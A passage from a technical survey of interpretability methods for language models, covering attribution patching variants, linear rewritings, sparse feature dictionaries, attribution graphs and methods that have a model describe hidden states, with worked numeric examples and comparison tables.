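A gradient describes only the starting point, so integrated gradients averages the gradients at several points between a and a′. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) gives a version that uses the midpoints of T equal steps, which makes the error shrink with 1/T² rather than 1/T. In the saturation example, four steps put the midpoints at score differences of 5, 3, 1 and −1. The average slope is 0.111, and multiplying it by the total change of −8 gives −0.89, close to the true −0.88. A single gradient at the halfway point, where the difference is 2, gives −0.84. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also found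 that midpoint gradients came close to the true effect of patching a whole hidden state, but reports this only for the place where the model reads out its answer.

Integrated gradients takes several passes per component if each component follows its own path, whereas patching a component takes one. It saves computation only if components share the passes, for example by moving the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other and collecting all the gradients along the way. But then other components change too, so the gradients no longer estimate the effect of patching one component alone.

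Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curvature of the score. If δ is the change a′ − a, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, their estimate is

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For instance, if the score is a² and the patch changes a from 3 to 4, the true effect is 16 − 9 = 7. The gradient alone gives 6, and the curvature term adds the missing 1. The ratio of the curvature term to the gradient term is 1/6 here. A ratio near 1 or above means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the saturation example the ratio is about 4, which correctly indicates a large error. But the corrected estimate is only −0.10, because the curvature at the starting point is also far too small. For large changes like this one, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several steps and correct each. With five steps, the method reduced the error by up to 82 percent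 on Llama-3.1-8B.

They trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting a neuron's estimate with its own curvature gave errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction. AtP\* succeeds by recalculating only the next operation, but it does this for the inputs of a softmax, where the next operation is often the problem, so its success is little evidence about neurons.

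According to Zhang and Wang, the second-order method takes one forward pass and two backward passes, and each component it corrects needs its own curvature term. Patching the same component exactly takes only one forward pass and leaves no error to correct.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang did use the budget for exact patches in a later paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). In a GPT-2 example, four components carried 80 percent of the error. Many of the other errors on a prompt had the same sign, so the researchers patched a small sample, took the median error and added it to all the estimates they hadn't checked. If the sampled errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, every unchecked estimate goes up by 0.2. They used the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

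On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact patches per layer, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using all the patches on the largest estimates. Corrections learned on some prompts also worked on other prompts from the same task. For factual completions, they cut the error in each head's average effect by 75 to 79 percent without any patching on the new prompts. The team projects that the corrections save more computation than the initial measurements require only after a few thousand prompts, so the approach is better suited to large studies of one task than to quickly examining a single answer.

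### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same amount of compute as attribution patching but changes the backward pass. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. This means treating some nonlinear terms as constants. For example, the normalization scale and the nonlinear part of each activation function keep their values from the original prompt.

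GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, shows why this can help. It multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. At an input of −1, the factor is 0.16, so the output is −0.16. At an input of 1, the output is 0.84, so a patch that moves the input from −1 to 1 raises the output by 1. But GELU's gradient at −1 is −0.08, so ordinary attribution patching predicts that the output will fall by 0.17. Holding the factor at 0.16 predicts a rise of 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, which is too small but in the right direction.

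The team compared attribution patching (AtP) and relevance patching (RelP) with true activation patching on 100 pairs of "Mary and John" prompts. The table shows each method's correlation with the true effects for three kinds of component.

| Model | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | MLPs, AtP | MLPs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
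| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

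The gains are large for MLPs and the residual stream. For attention, ordinary attribution patching already worked well in most models, and in GPT-2 small it did slightly better. This is partly because the experiment let the attention weights vary, as the ordinary method does.

The results for Qwen2 7B are the most relevant to current models and the weakest. Qwen2 7B is the largest model tested but one of only two from its family, so the table doesn't show whether its size caused the weak results. A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, since estimates that were all double the true values would still have a correlation of 1.

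In a separate test on Pythia 70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used relevance patching to find small sets of learned features that reproduce the model's choice of singular or plural verbs. These sets preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those found using integrated gradients with ten steps, and finding them took less computation.

The accuracy of any of these estimates on one model is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots. In one, π0.5, attribution patching predicted that changes to directions in the instructions would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but the true effect was negative. A sample of exact patches on the model under study is therefore worth running even when the method has been accurate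 on other models.

### Exact linear rewriting for one prompt

Relevance patching holds some nonlinear terms constant. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) holds all of them constant, which turns the whole model into a linear function for one prompt.

This works because each nonlinear step can be written as a factor that depends on the input, multiplied by the input itself. Normalization multiplies a state by one over its scale. A gated activation function multiplies a value by a gate. Attention multiplies the information at each position by an attention weight. Golden runs the model, freezes every factor at the value it took, and calculates the Jacobian of what remains. This "detached Jacobian" has one matrix J⁺ᵢ for each input token, and the final state is

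y = J⁺₁x₁ + J⁺₂x₂ + … + J⁺ₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i. Each term is one token's share of the final state, including what reached it through intermediate heads and MLPs. The sum has no constant term, so the method needs a model whose layers add no fixed vector. Many recent open models meet this condition.

The reconstruction in Golden's original version had a relative error of about one in a million at standard 32-bit precision, on models from families including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Golden's later *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports an error below 10⁻¹³ at double precision, so the remaining difference is rounding error. The ordinary Jacobian gives a result far from the model's output. For an eight-token prompt, the calculation takes about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B.

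An approximation that exactly matches a function at one input may still be wrong about the effect of changing that input. For example, freezing one factor of x² at x = 3 gives 3x, which correctly equals 9 at that point. But if x rises to 4, 3x rises by 3, to 12, while x² rises by 7, to 16. The ordinary derivative at x = 3 is 6, which predicts the change much better, even though multiplying it by x gives 18 instead of 9. The detached Jacobian, like 3x, reproduces the output but mispredicts how it would change.

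There are also infinitely many matrices that reproduce the output exactly. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(x · x) maps x to y, regardless of how the model computed y. Golden's matrices are more informative than this one because they follow the model's own operations, not because their reconstruction error is tiny.

Golden acknowledges that the matrices hold only at the input they were calculated for and would be very different at nearby inputs, but argues that this matters less for language models, since their inputs are always embeddings of real tokens and there is no obvious need to explore the space between them. But causal questions often compare two real prompts. The scales, gates and attention weights would all take new values on the Beijing prompt, and the matrices from the Barcelona prompt don't contain those values.

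Freezing attention weights hides every component that works by redirecting attention. In GPT-2, four heads steer the Name Movers away from "John". With the weights frozen, the Name Movers copy "Mary" at full strength whatever those four heads do, so they get no credit for steering. The MLP in the Barcelona example does get credit, because the later head copies its output. How much this omission matters depends on the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites an experiment on steering models towards or away from refusing requests, in which freezing all attention scores lowered performance by only 8.83 percent.

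Golden used the matrices to change what models write, as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. A matrix calculated on "The Golden Gate", applied to the prompt "Here is a painting of the", made Qwen 3 8B continue with the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the matrix contains information that later layers can use. But ordinary steering vectors can also introduce a topic, and these are pilot results with one example for each of three models. The experiments also don't test whether the matrices correctly identify what caused the original output.

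### Following the logit back to the input

Another way to count indirect effects is to extend direct logit attribution backwards. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) first splits each attention layer's contribution to a logit by the position it came from. The paper's simpler method, the Logit explanation, adds up each position's contributions over layers and credits the total to the token at that position. But by the middle layers, the state at "upon" in "Once upon a" also contains information from "Once", so this method can credit "upon" with some of the effect of "Once".

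The fuller version, ALTI-Logit, estimates what share of each state comes from each input token and divides the credit accordingly. Suppose the states at "upon" and "a" add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time", and the token "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second. ALTI-Logit then assigns "upon" a credit of 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6, whereas the Logit explanation would assign it 10.

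Dividing the credit by share assumes that every part of a state matters equally to the logit. Suppose half of a state comes from "upon" and half from "Once", but the head copies only the part from "upon". Then "upon" should get all the credit, but the method gives it only half. Like the detached Jacobian, the method treats the attention weights as fixed. It also splits only the attention layers' contributions by token, leaving the MLPs' contributions to the logit separate.

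To test the explanations, Ferrando and colleagues used sentences in which a grammatical rule determines the next word. In "A report about the Impressionists has", the verb must agree with "report". GPT-2 small's logit for "has" was 3.1 higher than its logit for "have", and ALTI-Logit identified "report" as the main contributor. Across several such tests and models, both of their methods ranked the grammatically relevant words higher than two gradient methods and a word-deletion method did. ALTI-Logit did best on subject-verb agreement, where the relevant word can be far from the verb.

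However, a model can choose the right verb without using the word that grammar points to, so an explanation that agrees with grammar isn't necessarily correct. The model's mistakes are better evidence. In GPT-2 XL, the relevant words contributed differently when the model preferred the wrong form, and Ferrando and colleagues conclude that errors become much more likely when those words contribute little.

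### Jet expansions

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, by Chen, Xu and colleagues, splits the output by the route through the layers instead of by input token. This split is easy to compute in a linear model. Suppose the input is 1, the first layer adds 2 times what it receives, and the second adds 3 times what it receives. The output is (1 + 2)(1 + 3) = 12, which equals 1 + 2 + 3 + 6. The 1 passes through neither layer, the 2 and the 3 each pass through one, and the 6 passes through both. The 6 is an indirect effect of the first layer, but direct attribution would credit it to the second.

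Each attention layer or MLP doubles the number of routes. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 of each, so it has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, routes. Researchers therefore have to choose which ones to examine.

Real layers are nonlinear, so their response to a sum isn't the sum of their responses to its parts. Chen and colleagues approximate each part's response with a jet, which is a Taylor series cut off after k terms beyond the constant:

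f(c) + f′(c)(y − c) + … + f⁽ᵏ⁾(c)(y − c)ᵏ/k!

Here y is the layer's full input, and c is the part under study. A weighted average of the jets for all the parts approximates the layer's output. The expansion is exact only if it includes the remainder, which is the difference between the two.

The remainder can contain the most important effect. The unit discussed earlier outputs only the excess of its input over 3, so if two earlier components supply 2.5 each, it outputs 2. But at 2.5 its output and all its derivatives are zero, so both jets are zero at every order, and the whole 2 ends up in the remainder. The theory assumes smoother functions than this, but a smooth unit with a sharp bend would behave much the same. The effect needs both components, so no split between separate routes could describe it properly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder need not vanish as k grows.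 They present the method as a way of rewriting a model, though in some of their experiments the expanded terms alone came close to the model's logits.

If f is the final normalization and unembedding, c is an earlier hidden state and y is the final one, then setting k = 0 leaves only f(c), which is the logit lens. Chen and colleagues propose higher orders as a generalization. These also use y, so they pull the reading towards the final output. In a model without a final normalization, f is linear, and k = 1 would give the final output at every layer. A higher order therefore isn't necessarily better for finding intermediate concepts, which the tuned lens hides for much the same reason.

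Some routes can also be studied without a prompt. The route from the embedding straight to the unembedding depends only on the current token, so one can calculate which next tokens it favours after each token in the vocabulary. This gives a table of word pairs that the model's weights favour by default. Chen and colleagues use such tables to compare models during pretraining and after fine-tuning. This comparison is difficult with methods that explain one answer at a time.

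### Choosing between cost and exactness

Of these methods, only activation patching measures what the model does after a change. The others either calculate what it would do under some simplification or break down what it has already computed.

| Method | Cost | Exactness | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | One forward pass per component and pair of prompts | Exact for that replacement | How does the output change if this component takes its value from the other prompt? |
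| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components | Estimate, poor for saturated attention and cancelling effects | Which components should one patch first? |
| AtP\* | As above, plus less than two forward passes and up to one backward pass per layer | Fewer misses, but no guarantee | Which important components might the simpler estimate miss? |
| Integrated gradients | One set of passes per step, for each component unless they share a path | Approaches the true effect if it follows the component's own path | How large is an effect when the response is strongly curved? |
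| Relevance patching | Same as attribution patching | Usually closer for MLPs and the residual stream, weaker on Qwen2 7B | Which components should one patch first? |
| Detached Jacobian | About 10 seconds for eight tokens on a 3-billion-parameter model | Exact up to rounding, for one prompt only | How did each input token contribute, given the attention weights, gates and scales in this run? |
| ALTI-Logit | No retraining or patching | Approximate shares, with attention held fixed | Which input tokens supplied the attention layers' contribution to the logit? |
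| Jet expansions | For each part, one forward pass and k backward passes | Exact only with the remainder | Which routes through the layers lead to the output? |

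## Can a reading be given in learned features instead of words?

A lens can return only vocabulary tokens, so it can't name a concept that has no token, and it has only one token for both the insect and software meanings of "bug". Researchers can avoid this limit by training a dictionary of directions, called features, and describing a hidden state by the few features active in it. But the features are unlabeled after training, and researchers often name them after the tokens they promote. They find those tokens with the logit lens, so its errors can carry over into the labels.

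### What a sparse dictionary learns

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions that each stand for one concept. It is a small network trained on the hidden states of one layer. Its encoder gives each feature an activation

a_i = f(k_i · h + b_i)

where f sets low values to zero. Its decoder adds up the features' directions v_i in those amounts, plus a constant, to give a reconstruction ĥ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise

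‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |a_i|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity. Suppose the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the hidden state is (3, 4). The state equals exactly 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. The activity penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Real dictionaries have far more features than the state has dimensions. One dictionary for the smallest GPT-2 has about 32,000 features for a state with 768 dimensions.

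A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features therefore approximate a step of the computation, whereas an SAE's describe a state.

*A Weight-Based OOC Explanation of SAE Features* (2026) notes that the features this training produces are unlabeled. The usual way to label one is to run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and have a language model summarise what they share. This takes a lot of computation, and it shows what activates the feature but not what the feature does.

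*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) uses a shortcut that Bloom and Lin suggested in 2024. It applies the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction v_i and treats the top 20 tokens as a "faithful explanation of the feature's role". This is reasonable for a feature that affects the output directly, but a feature in an early layer may work by changing what later layers do, and then its top tokens can be meaningless.

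### What activates a feature, and what later layers do with it

*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both gaps. It labels a feature twice, by the tokens that activate it and by the tokens it promotes, and it includes the effects that pass through other layers.

To find the promoted tokens, they start from the decoder direction v and calculate

W_U (I + J_L) … (I + J_ℓ₊₁) v

Here J_j is the Jacobian of what layer j adds to the stream, and I is the identity, which represents the stream carried past the layer unchanged. (The full formula has separate factors for attention and the MLP.) If every J_j were zero, this would reduce to the logit lens.

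For example, let v be (1, 0), and let the unembedding rows be (1, 0) for the fragment "theless" and (0, 1) for "summit". The logit lens gives "theless" a score of 1 and "summit" a score of 0. If a later MLP adds (0, 3) in response to v, the transported direction is (1, 3), which gives "summit" a score of 3 and "theless" a score of 1.

The method finds the tokens that activate a feature by working backwards from the encoder direction k. It computes which change to the input embedding would most increase the feature's activation, then ranks every token by how closely swapping it in for the current one would match that change. Each of the two calculations takes about one pass through the relevant layers, because neither has to build the full Jacobian.

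The approach resembles the Jacobian lens, which Lee and colleagues did not test against because it appeared a month later. The derivative is better justified in their approach, because it describes the effect of adding a little of a feature, whereas the Jacobian lens multiplies the derivative by a whole hidden state.

Some features are much easier to read with Query Lens than with the logit lens. For the encoder direction of one GPT-2 feature, the logit lens gives "stuff", "grain" and "issance", while Query Lens gives "Food", "grocery" and "famine". For the decoder direction of another, the logit lens gives "resil" and "soDeliveryDate", while Query Lens gives "forestry" and "deforestation".

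Lee and colleagues tested the lists in two ways. For the input score, they collected a feature's most strongly activating tokens from at least 20 sentences and measured the share that appeared among the method's top 25. For the output score, they amplified the feature on 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that", took the 25 tokens that rose most in the ranking, and measured the share that the method had listed. The table gives the better of two logit lens versions for each score.

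| Model | Input score, logit lens | Input score, Query Lens | Output score, logit lens | Output score, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11.7% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 2.1% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.6% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The gain from Query Lens is large for inputs but modest for outputs. Even its lists miss at least five of every six tokens that a feature promotes most. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens on outputs, probably because its translators are trained on whole hidden states rather than single directions. The closest alternative was to set the feature to a fixed value and record how the logits changed. This method scored within a point of Query Lens on the Gemma and Qwen models, and slightly higher on transcoder features from Qwen 3 4B, though the results depended on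 the value chosen.

GPT-5-nano also rated from 0 to 10 how well each list of tokens fitted a single theme. Query Lens raised the averages by 0.7 to 1.9 points, to between 4.0 and 7.0. Many lists therefore still mix themes, and a coherent list can misrepresent what the feature does.

Near the output, the plain logit lens can be better than Query Lens. In a test on Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, Query Lens had an output score of 4.6 percent at layer 7, compared with 1.0 percent for the logit lens. At layer 22, Query Lens scored 15.6 percent and the logit lens 18.3 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute this to noise from Jacobians that vary between contexts. The noise is worth accepting when most of a feature's influence passes through later layers, but not when few layers remain.

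They also used the Jacobians to study how later layers pick up a feature. Their "subspace channel hypothesis" is that each layer reads features only through its own small set of directions. They took 1,000 features from each source layer of GPT-2 small and calculated how each later layer would respond. For each of the 66 pairs of layers, they fitted a linear map from features to responses that could use only 64 dimensions. On features left out of the fitting, the maps explained 57 percent of the responses' squared length.

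Maps into the same later layer overlapped by 0.57 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and maps into different layers by 0.15. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 64/768, or 0.08. This clear contrast shows that a layer writes its responses in similar directions wherever the feature comes from, which is a different claim from the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues compared the maps' column spaces, and if a map W turns a feature v into the response Wv, its column space contains the responses. The directions that the layer reads lie in the row space, so comparing row spaces would test whether those are also similar.

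### Splitting a lens score into features

Query Lens explains a feature with tokens. Sparse Readout Prism, the method that He and colleagues used on the "bug" example, explains a token's score with features. Its dictionary comes from the unembedding, not from hidden states:

1. Subtract the average row from each row of the unembedding and scale the result to length 1.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these rows, with at most 256 features per row in the main tests.
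3. Undo the scaling, and record whatever part of each row the features fail to reproduce.
4. To explain a score, take the state that the lens passes to the unembedding. Multiply its inner product with each feature's direction by that feature's amount in the token's row.

The token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions, the average row's share and the unexplained remainder. The average row's share cancels when one token's logit is subtracted from another's.

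Suppose the features are (1, 0) for insects and (0, 1) for software faults, and the row for "bug" is their sum, (1, 1). The states (0, 4) and (4, 0) both give "bug" a logit of 4, so the logit can't show whether it comes entirely from the software feature, as in the first state, or entirely from the insect feature, as in the second.

In the real example about the programmer, "bug" led "insect" by 20.37 logits. The features accounted for 20.43 and the remainder for −0.06, and the leading features concerned crashes, debugging and defects. To test whether such differences appear beyond chosen examples, He and colleagues used sentences labelled with the intended sense of an ambiguous word. They picked eight features per sense from one set of sentences and predicted the sense in another. On Qwen3.5-9B, they predicted the sense correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent when they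 shuffled the labels before picking features. A simple classifier on the whole state reached 97 percent, so the features add no information, but they reduce it to a few parts a person can inspect.

He and colleagues compared the reconstructions with those of six simpler methods on 8,009 logit differences from six models. A reconstruction succeeds if it favours the same token as the original score and has an error below 50 percent.

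| Method | How it rebuilds the unembedding | Success rate | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Readout Prism | Up to 256 learned features per row | 77% | 10% |
| Ridge regression | Fit to the 128 nearest rows | 63% | 29% |
| Large k-means dictionary | 256 of 65,536 cluster centres per row | 59% | 36% |
| Small k-means dictionary | 256 of 16,384 cluster centres per row | 53% | 46% |
| Single cluster | One of 65,536 cluster centres | 43% | 57% |
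| Weighted neighbours | Average of the 128 nearest rows | 34% | 67% |
| Principal components | 256 directions shared by all rows | 25% | 75% |

The method is least reliable when the model gives the two tokens nearly equal logits. Its success rate ranged from 23 percent for the closest pairs to 97 percent for those furthest apart, although the average error in logits hardly changed.

The approach also works better for some models than others. When He and colleagues replaced the whole unembedding with its dictionary reconstruction, the top token stayed the same in 90 percent of states for Ministral-3-8B but in only 33 percent for Gemma-4-E2B. The Gemma reconstruction captured 83 percent of the variance in the unembedding's rows, so a dictionary can capture most of the variance and still change most predictions.

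An ablation check removed one feature's direction from the state and measured how far the logit difference fell. The fall closely followed the feature's contribution, with an r² of 0.83 to 0.93 across the six models, compared with at most 0.06 for random features. But on the three Qwen models, the fall was typically 1.3 to 1.7 times the contribution, because feature directions overlap. For example, if a score's direction is the sum of the features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the state is (5, 0), the contributions are 5 and 3. Removing the first feature's direction leaves (0, 0), which eliminates both contributions, so the score falls by 8 instead of 5.

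This check is narrower than the ablations in earlier sections because the removal happens just before the unembedding, so no later layer is affected. The check shows that the contributions describe the score well, but not that the model uses the features in its computation.

The features do help to compare lenses. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, a Jacobian lens fitted on English text gave "London" and one fitted on Chinese text gave 伦敦. The same feature contributed most to both scores. When two such lenses disagreed on the top token, they shared the same top feature in 44 percent of cases on Qwen3.5-9B and about 60 percent on Ministral-3-8B. So many disagreements are about a word's language rather than its meaning, but many others aren't. The summary of an earlier version by He and colleagues called the dominant feature "stable", which these figures don't support.

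That summary also described the method as using no corpus, but the revised recipe uses predictions on English Wikipedia text to help decide which rows to emphasise in training. The dictionary is still independent of the text used to fit any lens, though it may not be neutral between languages.

### Tracing a prediction through features

Sparse Readout Prism starts from a finished state and doesn't show how the model arrived at it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) connects features from different layers into an attribution graph, which traces a prediction back to the words of the prompt.

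They use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature takes its input from one layer and helps rebuild the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP. They trained versions for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 300,000 to 30 million features. Replacing the small model's MLPs with the best transcoder gave the same top token on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the figure.

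A substitute that fails half the time can't be used to explain the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They fix the attention weights and normalization scales at their values from the original model's run, and add back the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder missed. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. But as with the detached Jacobian, an exact match on one prompt doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is the same.

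The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the missed parts (error nodes) and the output logits. The strength of the connection from a feature s to a later feature t is

A = a_s w

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the derivative of t's input with respect to that activation, with the nonlinear steps held fixed. The incoming connections of a feature add up to its input. For example, a feature might receive 3 from an earlier feature, 1 from a word in the prompt and 2 from an error node, for a total of 6. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph can't explain where that last third came from.

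About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand to make a readable diagram.

Their worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features for writing its first letter in the right place, and these activate features for writing "DAG". Other features, which represent being inside an acronym that starts with N, also support the answer. A lens could show "D" or "DAG" at some layer, but it couldn't show a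 feature for putting an A in second place, because no token has that meaning.

"National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph leaves out because it holds attention weights fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain attention weights through pairs of features.

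Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features in the original model and observing the effects on other features and on the output. The effects mostly agreed qualitatively with the graphs. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples presumably come from that quarter.

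### How serious are the objections?

Every dictionary leaves something out, and the usual defense of these methods is that they make the gap visible. Attribution graphs display error nodes, and He and colleagues designed their released tool to withhold an explanation when the reconstruction of a score is too poor. This is a real advantage over ordinary lenses, which give no such warning. But showing the gap doesn't recover the missing content, and if a large error node lies on the main path, the graph doesn't explain the step that matters most.

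The resources needed for training are a weaker objection than they used to be. Ameisen and colleagues say that a cross-layer transcoder takes significant resources to train, but each model needs this only once, and they found that simpler transcoders or even plain MLP neurons also give useful graphs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports using parts that the model already has. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* builds graphs from ready-made transcoders, so anyone working on a supported open model can skip the training. Sparse Readout Prism takes 6 to 12 hours to train on one A40 GPU. Fitting a Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-9B on the standard 1,000 sequences would take about 110 hours, according to an estimate by He and colleagues.

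The objection that features depend on the dictionary is harder to answer. He and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same model, Qwen3.5-2B, with different random seeds. In the larger of the two dictionary sizes they tried, a feature's closest counterpart in another dictionary had an average cosine similarity of only 0.31 to 0.34. They argue that groups of features are more stable than single ones. The third dictionary recovered 75 percent of the tokens that the other two both associated with one side of a comparison, such as "bug" against "insect". This is a lenient test, since it counts only tokens that two dictionaries had already found. The full groups from any two dictionaries shared about a fifth of their tokens. A finding that rests on a single feature should therefore be repeated with a second dictionary.

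Part of this instability may come from assuming that each concept has a single direction, an assumption Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) criticise in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. The position of a clock hand, for instance, takes two numbers to describe. A dictionary of single directions has to split it among several features, and many splits are equally good.

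Finally, the labels are guesses. He et al. had a language model draft them, and one author judged 85 of the 99 labels in their diagrams readable. Only 66 both named something relevant and belonged to a feature that contributed in the right direction. In one case, a feature for "happy" and "happily" slightly raised the score of "guilty" in a sentence about a jury. The label fits the feature's tokens well but doesn't help explain the verdict.

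A feature's label is a guess, but researchers can test it. Lee and colleagues labelled one GPT-2 feature with "Unicode", "FreeBSD" and "Linux", and when they amplified it, the model began writing about "Linux tools" after a neutral opening. Testing every node of a pruned graph this way would take hundreds of interventions for a single prompt.

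## Can a model describe a hidden state in sentences?

Lenses and feature labels give words or short phrases, and the reader has to work out how they fit together. Researchers have also tried giving a hidden state to a language model and having it describe the contents in sentences. These descriptions are far more expressive than a list of tokens, but the model writing them can add things that the state doesn't contain.

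### Inserting a state into a new prompt

The simplest methods need no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, take a hidden state from one prompt, insert it into another and let the model continue. For example, they used this procedure to see how Vicuna 13B, an open chatbot, processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales":

1. Run the model on the name and store the hidden state at its last token, for instance at layer 6.
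2. Write a second prompt that lists three other names with a short description of each and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Run the model on this prompt up to layer 6 and replace the state at "x" with the stored one.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and let the model write a description.

The second prompt contains nothing about Diana, so the description can come only from the inserted state and the model's own knowledge. With a state from layer 1 or 2, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes only Wales. With a state from layer 4, it described a title held by queens, and with one from layer 5, the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. With a state from layer 6, it named Diana and added the years of her birth and death. The last token's state therefore seems to represent more and more of the name over the first six layers, where the logit lens mostly gives noise.

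The state need not have contained the dates, because once it identifies Diana, the later layers can supply the rest. Ghandeharioun and colleagues accept that their method shows only what a model can decode with the help of those layers. The same doubt applies to their finding that states from Vicuna 7B generally gave better descriptions when inserted into Vicuna 13B. The larger model may have decoded the states better, or it may have stored more information about the people and places described.

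Haozhe Chen, Carl Vondrick and Chengzhi Mao published SelfIE in the same year. It also inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and has the model interpret that state.

The logit lens is a special case of this procedure. If the state is inserted into the second run after the last layer, at the position where the model makes its prediction, only the final normalization and unembedding act on it, so the second prompt has no influence. In the "Paris" and "Rome" example, the state (7, 1) would give "Paris" 73 percent whatever the second prompt was. Applying an affine map to the state before inserting it gives the tuned lens. Inserting the state at an earlier layer allows a richer answer, but also gives the model more opportunity to add information that was not in the state.

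The extra layers help with predicting the next token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a second prompt that only repeats tokens, in the form "A→A; B→B", which encourages the model to name what the inserted state represents. From layer 10 upward, the resulting predictions matched the model's own more often than those of the logit lens or a regression-based tuned lens did, in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. In the first ten layers, the method was no better than the logit lens.

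They also used GPT-J to extract facts such as a company's CEO from the state at the company's name. This worked in 48 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for a trained probe, and the method did significantly better than the probe on 6 of 12 kinds of fact. But the comparison favored the method, because its answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens for any choice of insertion layer, while the probe had a single guess. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe.

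### Training a model to answer questions

A model that has never received hidden states as input may read them badly, so the next step is to train it. Pan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as LatentQA. They trained the model on synthetic conversations in which the system prompt contains an instruction to behave a certain way, for example like a pirate. During training, the model receives hidden states from such a conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The researchers know the correct answer because they know the instruction.

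*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of training data. One consists of yes-or-no questions about texts from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive. In the other, the model predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the passage the states came from, so any text can provide examples. The full mixture has about a million examples. Training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B.

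A prompt to the oracle might be "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark is a placeholder for one hidden state. If v is the inserted state and h the oracle's own state at the placeholder, the new state is

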